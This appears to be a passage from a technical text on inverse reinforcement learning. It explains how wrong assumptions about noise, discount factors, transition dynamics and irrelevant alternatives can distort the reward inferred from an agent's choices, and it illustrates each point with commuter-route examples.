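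An analyst who needs only the best policy can tolerate more error in the noise model. If she fits the ordinary softmax model, she can recover that policy as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit for agents who are still learning. If the analyst knows only that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero, she can infer the preferred action in each state but nothing general about the other actions. To infer how much worse those are, she needs a stronger assumption, such as the softmax rule.

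Even confusing the two common softmax models can give the wrong best policy. In the earlier example with a 28-minute motorway, a commuter who follows the soft Bellman equation takes the motorway on only 43 per cent of mornings, because the old road offers a choice of two streets. An analyst who applies softmax to ordinary optimal values, with the correct τ of 5, will infer that the old road is better by the equivalent of 1.5 minutes, when it is actually two minutes slower.

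### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

A wrong discount factor is more serious than a wrong temperature, because it interacts with reward shaping. Suppose an agent can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a shop on the way, which gives her a reward of −9 at the first step and 10 at the next. With γ = 0.95, the trip to the shop is worth −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5. There is only one way home from the shop, so we can infer only this total from her choices.

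An analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 will accept any rewards for which the reward for going to the shop plus 0.9 times the reward for leaving it equals 0.5. Rewards of 90.5 for going and −100 for leaving fit perfectly. If she later learns that γ is 0.95 and plans with that value, the trip appears to be worth 90.5 − 95 = −4.5, and she will advise against it. If she had assumed 0.95 from the start, the trip would have been worth 0.5 under every pair of rewards that fit.

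Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the error in γ is. With an assumed γ of 0.949, a second reward of −1,000 would be enough to reverse the advice. But such examples work only when very large rewards nearly cancel. If the analyst knew that no reward exceeded 100 in size, an error of 0.001 in γ could change the value of this trip by at most 0.1.

Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem when the reward depends on where the agent lands. In an example from the same paper, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land it directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. If the direct landing is worth 3 and the diagonal ones 0, a step to the right is worth 1 on average. The average is also 1 if the direct landing is worth −1 and each diagonal one 2, so behaviour on the slippery grid can't distinguish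 the two rewards. On a grid where the agent doesn't slip, it should go right under the first reward and avoid going right under the second.

There is one exception, for agents who apply softmax to ordinary optimal values. If the analyst uses the fitted reward to plan in the original environment, with the same wrong γ or transition probabilities she used for fitting, she gets the agent's most frequent actions, which are the best ones. Errors appear when she corrects her assumption or uses the reward in another environment.

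When choices are nearly uniform, a tiny error in the choice probabilities can also turn the inferred reward into its opposite. Requiring the reward to have a minimum length doesn't prevent this, because a large shaping term can meet the requirement while the choices stay nearly uniform.

These are all worst cases, and more structure can give better guarantees. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies settings where the state is hidden and must be estimated from observations. If the effect of old errors fades quickly enough, the error in these estimates grows only in proportion to the error in the assumed dynamics.

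A wrong temperature can, however, reduce performance when the new objective includes an entropy bonus of fixed weight. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, so that the learned reward will work in others. Their main results assume a known temperature. If it is wrong, their guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model. Their performance measure includes the entropy bonus, so a reward twice as large as it should be makes the new policy too deterministic.

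### Adding a third option

Under the softmax rule, the log-odds between two options depend only on those two options. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. The standard counterexample involves a traveller who drives on half of all mornings and takes a red bus on the rest. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour:

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus | Log-odds of car against red bus |
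|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | | 0 |
| After, as softmax predicts | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| After, if she ignores colour | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.69 |

Suppose she ignores colour. An analyst who fits the softmax rule to her new choices will then infer that the car is better than a bus by 0.69τ, whereas her old choices implied that the two were equally good. With 100 mornings before the change and 100 after, the shift of 0.69 would have a standard error of 0.32, so it would be just large enough to reject the softmax rule at the 5 per cent level.

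A failure often means that similar options share private reasons. Heavy luggage makes both buses less attractive, so the private amounts ε are not independent, and a nested logit model that groups the buses would fit better. Alternatively, the record may combine several people. If half of them always drive and half always take a bus, the pooled shares will be 50% for the car and 25% for each bus, even if each person follows the softmax rule. Fitting each person separately would reveal this.

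Such failures are common in at least some kinds of data. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) collected similarity judgments in online surveys and found widespread violations of IIA, even when the questions were generated at random. One of its tests fits a model, simulates new data from it, and checks whether the real data look typical of the simulations.

An analyst who has market data but can't add an option can test the softmax rule with a regression. *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) starts from the logarithm of the ratio of each product's market share to the share of people who buy nothing. Under the softmax rule, this logarithm depends only on the product's own features. The test adds measures of how closely rival products resemble it. If those measures help explain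 market shares, the rule fails.

### Raising the stakes

The softmax rule with a constant τ also requires log-odds to grow in proportion to the value gap. In the earlier toll example, each minute saved raised the commuter's log-odds of taking the faster route by 0.2. Suppose that on one morning in ten she isn't paying attention and picks a route at random:

| Minutes saved | Log-odds without lapses | Log-odds with lapses | Share of fast trips with lapses |
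|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.7 | 84% |
| 20 | 4 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 40 | 8 | 2.9 | 95% |

Log-odds that level off like this suggest lapses of attention. An analyst who saw only the 40-minute choices would estimate an effect of 0.07 per minute instead of 0.2. Adding a lapse probability to the model would correct this.

If the log-odds keep rising but more slowly than predicted, there are two likely explanations. The noise may grow with the stakes, as in some of the experiments described earlier, or extra minutes may matter less and less to her. A toll can distinguish them. Suppose she takes the faster route on 80 per cent of mornings when it saves ten minutes, instead of the predicted 88, and the analyst adds a €3 toll to that route. If extra minutes matter less, each euro still lowers the log-odds by 0.6, and the share falls to 40 per cent. If τ is 44 per cent higher for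 these choices, each euro lowers the log-odds by only 0.42, and the share falls to 53 per cent. This assumes that the toll doesn't change how carefully she chooses.

### Predicting new choices

Another check is to fit the model to some choices and predict others. A random sample of held-out mornings is the easiest test to pass, because those mornings resemble the ones used for fitting. Suppose the commuter has the original three 30-minute routes and regards the two streets as interchangeable. She takes the motorway half the time and each street a quarter of the time. With τ = 5, the soft Bellman model fits perfectly if each street's reward is lowered by the equivalent of 3.5 minutes of travel. It also predicts new mornings on the same map perfectly. But if Station Street closes, the model predicts that she will use River Street on a third of mornings, and she will actually use it on half.

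The kind of prediction that fails can suggest what is wrong:

| Held-out choices | Likely causes of a failure |
|---|---|
| A random sample of mornings | Too many parameters for the amount of data |
| Later mornings | Her tastes or her level of care changed |
| Larger savings or tolls | Lapses, noise that varies with stakes, or a reward that isn't linear |
| A changed road map | Similar options, a wrong discount factor, wrong transition probabilities or the wrong shaping term |
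| Another activity | Her noise or her reward differs there |

Because of the scale ambiguity, held-out choices can't determine the temperature. Hao and colleagues suggest that future work could calibrate it with a validation criterion, but the criterion would have to be something other than predictive accuracy, such as measured results in the new environment.

### Why a good fit does not establish the reward

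A good fit is informative only if the model could have fitted badly. With an unrestricted reward, the softmax model can match any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it. The checks instead test the restrictions added to the model, such as a constant τ, a short list of features, or the same reward before and after a road closes.

A model can satisfy all these restrictions and still give the wrong reward. Suppose the motorway takes 28 minutes and the old road 30, with only one street open. The commuter wrongly believes that accidents make the motorway take 33 minutes on average. With τ = 5, she takes the old road on 65 per cent of mornings, and the analyst infers that she dislikes the motorway as much as five extra minutes of travel. As long as her false belief lasts, this reward predicts her choices in held-out data, after a third road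 opens, and after travel times change by known amounts. Yet an app that optimises it will send her on the old road, which takes two minutes longer.

The analyst could show her the accident records. If she then switches to the motorway, the most likely explanation is that she had a false belief. If she doesn't, she may really dislike the motorway, or she may not trust the records.
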